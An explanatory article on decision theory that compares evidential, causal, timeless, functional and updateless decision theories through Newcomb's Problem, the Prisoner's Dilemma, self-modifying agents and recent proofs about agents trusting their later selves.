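# Reflectively consistent decision theories and self-sacrifice without self-modification

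## Decision theories, plans and commitments

Decision theory is the study of which choices are rational for someone with given beliefs and aims. Some of its hardest cases concern plans that look good when a person makes them but bad when the time comes to carry them out. Suppose a group in danger can save itself by sending a few members to their deaths. One member gladly agrees to a fair draw to decide who goes, because the draw gives her a better chance of living than any other plan. If her name is then drawn and nothing forces her to go, is it rational for her to go?

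In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, claimed that agents with the right kind of decision theory would go to fight if a draft lottery selected them. Judging this claim requires some terms, most of which predate it.

### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Most decision theories rank acts by expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if she performs the act.

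The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He is arguing from dominance, where one act dominates another if it does better however the world turns out. Such arguments are reliable only when the act does not affect how the world turns out, and studying affects whether he passes. Suppose passing has a utility of 10, the effort of studying has a utility of −1, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

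Theorists disagree about what "makes no difference" means, and the disagreement divides evidential decision theory (EDT) from causal decision theory (CDT). Write *a* for the act, *x* for whatever the agent has already observed, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for its utility. Each theory tells the agent to choose the act with the highest total, summed over all outcomes:

EDT: Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*) × U(*o*)

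CDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) × U(*o*)

EDT and CDT differ only in CDT's use of the "do" operator. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent performs *a*. CDT uses the probability of the outcome if an outside intervention set the act to *a*, changing whatever the act causes and leaving everything else as it was. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises the theories in slogans: EDT picks the act with the best news value, and CDT picks the act with the best causal effect.

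*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a small example of how greatly what an action is evidence for can differ from what it causes. An agent can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we heard that a sensible person took the $1, we would guess that she had a reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

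The two formulas can also recommend opposite acts. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people like chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who do not. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore slightly lowers the risk of death in both groups. Suppose that half of all people carry the gene, including nine in ten chewers but only one in ten abstainers. An agent's chance of dying is then about 81% conditional on chewing and about 20% conditional on abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT holds her chance of having the gene at one half whatever she does. This gives her a 48.5% chance of dying if she chews and 55% if she abstains, so CDT recommends chewing. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has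 noticed her own craving already has the evidence that she may carry the gene, so chewing adds no further evidence and EDT recommends it too.

CDT can be stated without the "do" notation. The philosopher David Lewis put the causal facts into the states of the world instead. His formula sums P(*K*) × U(*K* and *a*) over every hypothesis *K* about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's act. The two versions agree in ordinary cases. CDT and EDT also agree as long as an act is correlated only with things it causes.

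### The Prisoner's Dilemma

When two agents interact, the outcome for each depends on what the other does. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects are held in separate cells, and a prosecutor invites each to confess and testify against the other. Higher numbers are better, and Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
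| **Row confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column stays silent, Row gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If Column confesses, Row gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing therefore dominates for Row, and since the table is symmetrical, it dominates for Column too. Both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only her own move. Mutual confession is the only one in this game. An outcome is a Pareto optimum if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual confession is not a Pareto optimum, because mutual silence is better for both suspects. The other three outcomes are all Pareto optima, including the two in which one suspect gets her best result and the other gets her worst, so a Pareto optimum need not be fair.

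Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game now called the Prisoner's Dilemma in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash objected that behaviour over a hundred rounds does not settle what is rational in a single round. His point matters when a group asks someone to die, because players who meet again can reward and punish each other, but she will not be there for a second round.

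The payoffs also have to include everything the players care about. Suppose each suspect values the other's payoff as much as her own. Mutual silence is then worth 4 to each, one silence and one confession 3, and mutual confession 2, so silence dominates. This removes the dilemma without changing the theory of choice. Whether people who care about each other still face a dilemma depends on how much they care.

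### Acts, policies and two times to judge them

An act is something an agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each thing she might learn, e.g. "carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home". One can judge a policy before the relevant information arrives (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*), and the two judgements can differ.

In a draw with ten tickets, nine pay the holder $100 and the tenth obliges the holder to pay $300. Counting utility in dollars, the policy "enter, and pay if I lose" has an ex ante value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = $60, while staying out is worth nothing. Ex post, the holder of the tenth ticket compares losing $300 with losing nothing. Both calculations are correct, but they are based on different information.

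Readiness to pay has ex ante value only if something good depends on it, for instance if the organiser turns away everyone she expects to refuse. If she lets such people in, the policy "enter, and refuse to pay if I lose" is worth $90 before the draw, which is more than $60, so the ex ante view favours refusing. More generally, for someone who maximises expected utility, if a policy affects the world only through the acts it produces, the best policy ex ante lists the best act for each piece of information. The best policy can include other acts when somebody else responds to the policy itself.

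The formulas for CDT and EDT include *x*, so both theories evaluate an act ex post, in light of everything observed so far. A theory can also leave *x* out and rank whole policies, a feature MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness.

### Ulysses and the price of being tied

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he also wants to live. He knows that once he hears them he will want to steer towards them, so he has his men bind him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

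Ulysses is dynamically inconsistent. An agent is dynamically consistent if she chooses, when the time comes, what she earlier judged best for that time. As Groneck (2024) puts it for savers, her future selves have no incentive to leave the plan that was optimal ex ante. The modern study of the subject began with the economist Strotz's paper (1955), which opens with the passage about the ropes. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* showed that a person can be inconsistent even without a magic song, if she gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are and the weight falls at an uneven rate. Suppose she gives a weight of 1 to pleasures now, 0.5 to pleasures a day away and 0.45 to pleasures two days away, and can have a treat worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after. Today the treats count for 5 and 6.75, so she plans to wait. Tomorrow they count for 10 and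 7.5, so she takes the smaller one. Strotz proved that, in his model, a person will always keep to her plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period.

In Strotz's cases, as in Ulysses', the agent's desires change. Shefrin (2025) also calls people dynamically inconsistent if they decide which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold. That description is closer to the case of the group member whose name is drawn, since she wants to live exactly as much as she did before the draw and only her information has changed.

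Some people need to bind themselves even though neither their desires nor their information will change. Yudkowsky takes an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column then cooperates or exploits. If Row trusts and Column cooperates, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Row trusts and Column exploits, Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. Column also does better by exploiting when Row plays safe, so Row expects her to exploit and plays safe, and each gets 2. Column would gladly bind herself to cooperate, because Row would then trust her and she would get 3 instead of 2. She prefers to exploit a trusting Row throughout, so she isn't guarding against a change in her own preferences. Her commitment is meant to change what Row does, so Row has to know about it, whereas a private resolution would have been enough for Ulysses if he had been able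 to keep one.

People give something up when they commit themselves. McClennen supposes that Column's commitment reduces her payoff by 0.2, to 2.8, which is better than 2 but worse than the 3 she would have had if Row could have trusted her without it. Strotz gives everyday examples. People put money into Christmas savings clubs at poor rates of interest, and he took his salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned interest on it. A commitment also takes foresight, since nobody can bind herself against a situation she has not thought of, and it closes off options she may turn out to need. Strotz believed that people do not commit themselves more often for this last reason, because when the future is uncertain they will also give something up to keep their choices open.

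### Three ways to secure a later act

*Outside enforcement* changes the situation in which the agent will choose. It may take the choice away, as the ropes do, or attach a penalty to the wrong act, as a pension fund does when it charges for early withdrawals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of 2 for confessing would lower the payoffs for confession from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, making silence the dominant move. An agent who held any of the theories discussed so far would then stay silent, so we could not tell from her silence which one she holds.

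*Self-modification* changes the agent, not the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a story by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all either way, to get rid of witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and reels about the room inviting the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence. Milder forms could include a resolution that takes effect automatically, with no chance of second thoughts, or a computer program that rewrites its own decision rule. In each case, an earlier decision settles the later act.

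The remaining possibility is *a theory that recommends the act when the time comes*. The agent is free and her mind is unchanged, and she deliberates afresh and concludes that she should do it. The question about the draw concerns this third possibility. An onlooker who saw the woman walk to her death could not tell which of the three explained her action.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle rules out the other two. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives hours before the toxin is due to be drunk, and nobody has to drink it to keep the money. The rules forbid side bets and hypnotists. Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking the toxin brings only the illness. Someone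 who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention at midnight.

The philosophers David Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person can form the intention to drink the poison and will then drink it. They think rationality means following the way of deliberating that serves one's concerns best overall, even where it requires an act that, taken alone, serves them worse. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim for functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of her decision procedure and not a single physical act. They say that people who use the theory act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, without spending resources on the commitment. They also expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. This is close to what Yudkowsky calls reflective consistency, which means that someone who uses a theory would not wish for a different one.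 Others find it plainly irrational to swallow poison for money that is already in the bank, and they think a theory is refuted if it implies otherwise.

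## Newcomb's Problem: when a decision theory recommends its own replacement

In the toxin puzzle, the money goes to people who form an intention, while in Newcomb's Problem it goes to people who will predictably make a certain choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

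Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. EDT uses the probability of the million given the news of each choice:

Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. CDT treats the contents of box B as fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change them. If *p* is her probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every value of *p*, so CDT recommends taking both. Agents who follow CDT usually leave with $1,000, while agents who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000.

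### Why a CDT agent would rewrite herself

Suppose that the CDT agent learns about the boxes a day before the predictor examines her, and that she can edit her own decision rule. Yudkowsky has her compare leaving the rule as it is with adding an exception to take only box B if she faces Newcomb's Problem.

The predictor will examine whatever rule she has tomorrow, so editing it today will affect his prediction. If she leaves the rule alone, he will probably predict that she will take both boxes, and her expected payoff is $11,000. If she adds the exception, he will probably predict that she will take one box, so he will fill it, and her expected payoff is $990,000. Because CDT evaluates acts by their effects, it values editing the rule $979,000 more than leaving it alone.

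EDT gave the same two figures for the choice between the boxes. CDT gives them only on the day before, when the predictor has not yet made his prediction and her edit can influence it. The predictor does not need to be 99% accurate. If he is right with probability *q* whichever way she chooses, a free edit is worth making whenever *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when *q* is above 50.05%.

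CDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent in Yudkowsky's sense, since an agent who uses it wishes she had a different algorithm. The wish must come from her present standards, as it does here, because CDT itself recommends the exception. She need not be able to act on the wish. A person who thinks about Newcomb's Problem in advance and regrets being someone who takes both boxes is also reflectively inconsistent, even though she cannot edit her brain.

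Reflective inconsistency is broader than dynamic inconsistency. A dynamically inconsistent agent wishes that her later self would choose differently, so she wishes for a different algorithm and is reflectively inconsistent too. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent, and causal theorists can cite Newcomb's Problem as an example. The CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. Like McClennen's Column, she wants to bind herself only to influence someone else, in this case the predictor.

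Yudkowsky thinks that an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) is still dynamically inconsistent, because people who resolve early to take one box receive exactly what people who decide on the spot to take one box receive. A causal theorist would answer that only the early resolvers caused their good fortune. The charge of reflective inconsistency does not depend on who is right, since a CDT agent who cares only about money would prefer to modify herself to take one box. However, Yudkowsky had no general method for calculating the expected utility of a whole algorithm, so he could demonstrate the inconsistency only for particular problems.

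### EDT and the two sodas

EDT needs no exception for Newcomb's Problem, but Yudkowsky devised a converse problem, Newcomb's Soda, in which an EDT agent would want one. In a trial, half the subjects drink a soda that makes them want chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink a soda that makes them want vanilla. The desire is unconscious, and no subject knows which soda she drank. Each subject then chooses one ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, whichever ice cream she chooses, and everyone who chooses vanilla receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

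For an EDT agent, choosing an ice cream during the trial is evidence about which soda it was given, so chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 and vanilla 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000. A commitment made before the trial is not evidence about the soda, because a random procedure will assign the sodas half and half.

| EDT's valuation | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in front of the ice cream | $900,000 | $101,000 |
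| Committing before drinking the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent would therefore commit herself to vanilla if she could, and would otherwise eat chocolate. Her choice has no effect on which soda she drank, so eating chocolate costs her $1,000. CDT recommends vanilla at both times.

In the chewing gum problem, defenders of EDT appeal to a craving that the agent has noticed. They cannot do that here because the desire is unconscious. Yudkowsky finds it believable that a desire nobody can feel would match deliberate choices as closely as the 90% figure implies, because people are so good at rationalising the answer they already prefer.

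*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents a case against EDT that needs no hidden desires. An automated stock trader assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the trader perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks the trader for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. Her message explains all of this but does not reveal which situation is actual.

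EDT recommends paying when the message arrives. Given that the trader pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A trader that pays whenever the message arrives has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million for one that refuses. An EDT trader that thought about the scheme in advance would therefore want to be the kind that refuses.

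Yudkowsky put Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Soda to four friends who had not heard of either. Three took one box and one took both, and all four settled on vanilla in Newcomb's Soda, though one said chocolate first. He admits that the sample is small, but it shows that some people are drawn to the combination of one box and vanilla. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends this combination, but an agent following either theory would commit to it in advance.

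### Failures that do not count

A good decision theory can also give its user reason to want a different one. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a mother box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by the rule "take whichever box comes first in the alphabet". It can read her thoughts, so she can't satisfy it by taking box A in order to save her daughter. If she could edit herself, she would install the alphabetical rule for this choice, and Yudkowsky would think poorly of her rationality if she didn't. Her original rule is reflectively inconsistent here, but that doesn't count against it.

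He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only in decision-determined problems. In these, the payoffs can depend on the agent's decisions, including what sort of decision she will make later, but not on anything else about her, such as how she reasons, her genes or her name. He also requires that she definitely face the decision at some point.

Newcomb's Problem meets this standard. The agent's decision affects her payoff first through the predictor's choice of whether to fill box B, and again when she takes one box or two. Nozick's original version did not quite meet the standard, because his predictor left box B empty for anyone he expected to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who took one box after tossing a coin would thus have done worse than someone who took one box after reflection. Yudkowsky drops this provision.

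An agent can do badly without being reflectively inconsistent, as in the case of the gene that causes throat abscesses. A carrier who chews gum is more likely to die than a non-carrier who abstains, and she may well wish for different genes. But she has no reason to wish for a different way of making decisions, because given her genes, abstaining would only raise her risk.

CDT does perfectly well on a narrower class, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems. Their payoffs depend only on acts that the agent has already performed, and no other theory can systematically outdo CDT on them. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, he imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out which type of decision brings the best prospects and then decides that way. Gloria never wishes for another algorithm on these problems, but this is true by definition. Yudkowsky also gives her complete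 knowledge of how each problem works, and a usable theory has to say what an agent should do without that knowledge. He offered timeless decision theory (TDT) as the general theory of which Gloria is a special case. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own computation.

Reflective consistency alone doesn't show that a decision theory is good, because an agent can be consistent for a trivial reason. Yudkowsky describes a CDT agent so proud of his clear thinking that no bribe could persuade him to edit it. This agent values the method itself more than anything it could bring him, so Yudkowsky applies the test only to agents who care about outcomes and not about how they reach them. He jokes that an agent who always takes the alphabetically first option would be consistent too, since no decision theory comes before "alphabetical".

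### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Many causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box do better but deny that this makes them rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards people they expect to act irrationally, irrational people will be richly rewarded.

The philosopher James Joyce developed the reply in 1999 through two characters whom Yudkowsky discusses at length. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would be richer if she were Irene's type. But she knows she isn't, and the predictor knew it too, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did. When she wishes she were like Irene, she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice.

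This reply excuses CDT completely if Newcomb's Problem is like the Alphabetical Box, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is. Someone who hated CDT agents could scan people's brains and leave the box empty for every CDT agent, whatever she was going to choose. But Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone he expects to take one box, whether her reason is EDT, superstition or a liking for the letter B. They add that one cannot assume that one-boxing is irrational, since that is the point in dispute.

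Some people object that predictors of this kind do not exist. Yudkowsky answers with Derek Parfit's story of a man stranded in the desert who cannot lie convincingly and promises a passing driver a reward once they reach his home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character, so she will leave behind anyone who would refuse to pay once he was safe. She only wants her money back and has no wish to reward irrationality. A CDT agent who knew that refusing would have no later consequences would refuse, so she would leave him behind.

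These answers show that Newcomb's Problem is not rigged against one style of reasoning, but they don't show that Rachel chose wrongly. She can agree that the problem is decision-determined, and that yesterday she would gladly have edited herself, and still say that today the million is either in the box or not. Her critics judge a way of choosing by how well the people who use it do, while Rachel judges an act by what it adds to her situation. Reflective inconsistency counts against CDT only for someone who already accepts the critics' standard, at least in fair problems.

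Fairness has no precise definition yet. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one could punish everybody who acts the same way as a copy of a particular agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the copied agent always loses, while others may win by acting differently. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as unfair to the copied agent, but they had not found a general rule that excludes it.

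Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher and causal theorist, gave up the standard reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but kept CDT. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says that after decades as a convinced two-boxer he came to find this complaint self-pitying and wrong. He treats the agent's being decided on an act as an event separate from the act. If she is decided before the predictor examines her, her being decided causes both the prediction and the later act. Being decided on one box therefore causes her to get the million, so CDT recommends it.

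Spohn's account has difficulty with someone who first hears of the boxes when she is already standing in front of them. He suggests that she may discover she was committed to taking one box all along, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The account places the decision before the prediction, so it gives an agent who really decides afterwards no reason to take one box.

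### What CDT would turn itself into

Starting out with CDT can matter even for agents that can edit themselves. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that such an agent could make herself into Gloria by resolving to do whatever Gloria would do in any decision-determined problem she might meet, but Soares and Fallenstein show that CDT recommends a narrower change.

They imagine a CDT agent who will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent can edit herself before she is copied. Both players will have the edit, so editing herself to cooperate raises her payoff from 1 to 2, and CDT recommends it.

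Suppose she misses this opportunity, but each copy can edit herself after the copying. Each copy regards the other as causally independent and calculates that making herself cooperate would lower her own payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so neither makes the edit. Her aims and theory haven't changed, but the edit no longer has the same effects.

A CDT agent who edits herself adopts a rule that takes account of whatever the edit can affect. In Newcomb's Problem, the edited agent takes one box if the predictor examined her after the edit. If he relied on a brain scan from a week before the edit, she takes both boxes, because the edit could not affect the scan. Later edits cannot affect it either, so CDT gives her no reason to correct this.

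Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to show how this can lead to losses. A researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both her and an automated trader $150 million. Once she releases it, only a $100 million payment from the trader can stop it. She will release it only if she is confident that the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. A CDT trader that saw the danger early enough would edit itself to refuse, and the researcher would not release the virus because she would foresee the refusal.

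In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the trader's original code and bases her prediction on that. The trader can still edit itself before she decides whether to release the virus. A trader whose original code leads it to make the edit would do best, because the researcher would foresee the edit and leave the trader alone. But a CDT trader treats the copy's behaviour as independent of what it does now, so it concludes that the edit would not make an attack less likely and would raise the loss from an attack from $100 million to $150 million. It therefore declines to edit itself. If it were certain of an attack, it would even pay $49 million to prevent the edit.

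The limitation extends beyond this contrived example, in which a perfect predictor holds an early copy of the agent's mind. An agent who uses CDT to decide how to edit herself can influence only those expectations that other people form after the edit, or base on something the edit has changed. If she binds herself to a duty that requires sacrifice, she gains nothing in her dealings with people who had already made up their minds about her. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but work through the argument only for CDT.

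### Consistency and stability

A reflectively consistent agent is content to keep her decision theory, but she may be equally content with another. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if she would build or become only agents who think as she does in that respect.

He distinguishes the two properties with the example of a satisficer, an agent who accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. Suppose her threshold is 50, and she can build either another satisficer, with an expected utility of 60, or a maximiser, who always looks for the best option, with an expected utility of 80. She would approve of either, since both are above 50. She is reflectively consistent because she has no objection to a successor like herself, but she is not reflectively stable because she may build the maximiser instead. An agent who wants only to make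 paperclips is stable in that aim, since she expects successors with other aims to make fewer paperclips, which suggests that stability does not depend on whether an aim is good.

CDT has neither property in a world that contains Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would choose well on the spot, without first reconsidering its own dispositions. In 2009 he admitted that his algorithm had so far done this only in the simple cases, which he estimated were 95% of the published Newcomb-like problems. He knew of no good fixed algorithm for the more complex cases he was discussing with Wei Dai. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, was reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know". They based this on the examples they had tried and offered no general proof.

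### Proofs about updateless agents

The existing proofs concern Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent trusts her later self, meaning that she does not prefer to modify it in any of a given list of ways. They present their proofs as mathematical sketches.

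Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses her whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to, which rules out the Alphabetical Box. They pair any policy that includes self-modification, such as a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, with one on which the robot only pretends to solder and then behaves as the altered robot would have. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they have the same value, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify herself.

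If the assumption holds, such an agent can do whatever she would bind herself to do just as well without the binding. The theorem establishes consistency but not stability, since she may be indifferent between modifying herself and leaving herself alone. It also does not determine which acts her policy will contain. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.

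They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. An agent who follows it can fail to coordinate her own choices. Suppose she must twice choose between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets the first press before the second. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. She knows which press she is making, so the two presses are responses to different observations. If she expects to press red on the other occasion, she will press red on this one too and end up with $5.

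An agent with this fault would have reason to turn herself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues' second theorem rules out the fault by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it looks at least as good to her as her own act when she considers it separately. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable because under it the agent trusts herself merely by believing that her decisions are good.

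Their third theorem comes closer to what they want, since the agent does not need to know what she will choose later. It has five assumptions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to one observation only, and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing an act by modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify oneself and performing the act anyway.
- The response that looks best for one observation still looks best when the agent chooses it together with a response to another.
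- She knows that her later self will follow UDT 1.0.
- She expects an act that her later self picks as the best to be worth at least as much as the best act available.

Given all five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues consider the last one rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also assumes the agent can reason about her own probabilities without contradiction, which is difficult for any agent with limited time to think.

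Later work has tried to weaken these conditions. The abstract of *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that the agent can fall somewhat short of the best value, provided that the average shortfall disappears as she learns. It also claims that a single weaker condition can replace the assumption that she knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) instead considers whether an agent can verify a proposed modification at all. It concludes that self-reference leaves a gap that only restrictions such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals can close.

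Demski has published a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *understanding trust project update* as an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He is working instead on trust between agents who do update on what they observe, which he considers closer to what happens at the leading AI companies.

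## Two soldiers who reason alike: cooperation without a commitment

A CDT agent who expects to be copied will modify herself to cooperate with the copy, but one who has already been copied sees no reason to. Defenders of TDT and FDT say agents who follow those theories would cooperate in both situations without modifying themselves. Two soldiers under attack provide a simple test, because each can improve his own chances of survival by abandoning the other.

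The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed such a pair in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) and called their problem the Mortarmen's Dilemma. Two soldiers are holding a position with mortars, and each must decide whether to stay or run. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, treats it as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a soldier sacrifices his self-interest by refusing to desert.

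Call the soldiers Ames and Bell, and suppose that each cares only about his own survival. The table gives made-up survival chances, with Ames's listed first.

| | Bell stays | Bell runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ames stays** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| **Ames runs** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Running raises each man's chance by 0.2 whatever the other does, so it dominates staying. CDT therefore recommends that both run, which leaves each with a chance of 0.3. If both had stayed, each would have had 0.7.

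Ullmann-Margalit considered three remedies: mines that make it dangerous to run, punishment for deserters, and a norm of honour that the soldiers have absorbed. Mines and punishment would make staying the better choice, like the fine for confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to New Rambler Review's *Where Do Norms Come From?*, she held that people in such situations cannot easily reach a result that benefits them all without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions".

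Piper objects that these remedies dissolve the dilemma rather than solve it, because they change either the situation or what the soldiers want. She thinks two wholly self-interested people have no way out. If they promise each other to stay, each then faces the same dilemma in deciding whether to keep the promise. Defenders of TDT have to deny that there is no way out. They leave the soldiers selfish and the payoff table unchanged, and change only how each soldier reasons.

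### Choosing the output of a shared computation

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, introduced superrationality, by which players could reach the best joint result in a Prisoner's Dilemma without coercion or communication. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of this idea, though he claims only that it allows cooperation in a single round "under certain circumstances".

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) explains the theory with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of both but have not worked out the answer. According to a standard causal diagram, if neither of two events affects the other and you know all the causes of both, learning the outcome of one should not change what you expect of the other. Yet if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude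 that the Venus calculator does too, before any signal could have travelled between them. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the unknown answer, with arrows leading to both displays.

He treats decisions the same way. A decision is the answer to a calculation about what to do, so the diagram gets a node for that answer, with arrows to the agent's act and to anything else that runs or predicts the same calculation. A TDT agent works out what would follow throughout the diagram from each value the node could have, and picks the value with the best result.

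FDT follows the same procedure. In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, with *f* for the agent's decision function, it chooses the act with the highest total of:

FDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*f*(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

CDT intervenes on the act *a*, while FDT intervenes on the output of the function that produces the act. FDT also treats the observations *x* as the function's input, whereas CDT conditions its probabilities on them. This second difference doesn't matter for the gunners, because neither has seen anything of the other's choice.

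Suppose that Ames and Bell are exact copies with the same information, and that both know it. Ames reasons that if the function outputs "stay", he and Bell both stay and his chance is 0.7, while if it outputs "run", they both run and his chance is 0.3. He therefore stays, and Bell stays by the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same argument for twins in separate rooms, who get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. They credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's Problem.

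Ames needs no foresight for this, since he could hear of the attack, learn that Bell is his copy and decide within the same minute. Once he has decided to stay, he can be sure that Bell will stay too, and he may wonder whether to run and raise his chance to 0.9. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same second thought in Newcomb's Problem. An FDT agent works out what would happen if he ran by imagining his decision function giving a different output. In that case Bell would run too, because he shares all of Ames's reasoning, including the second thought.

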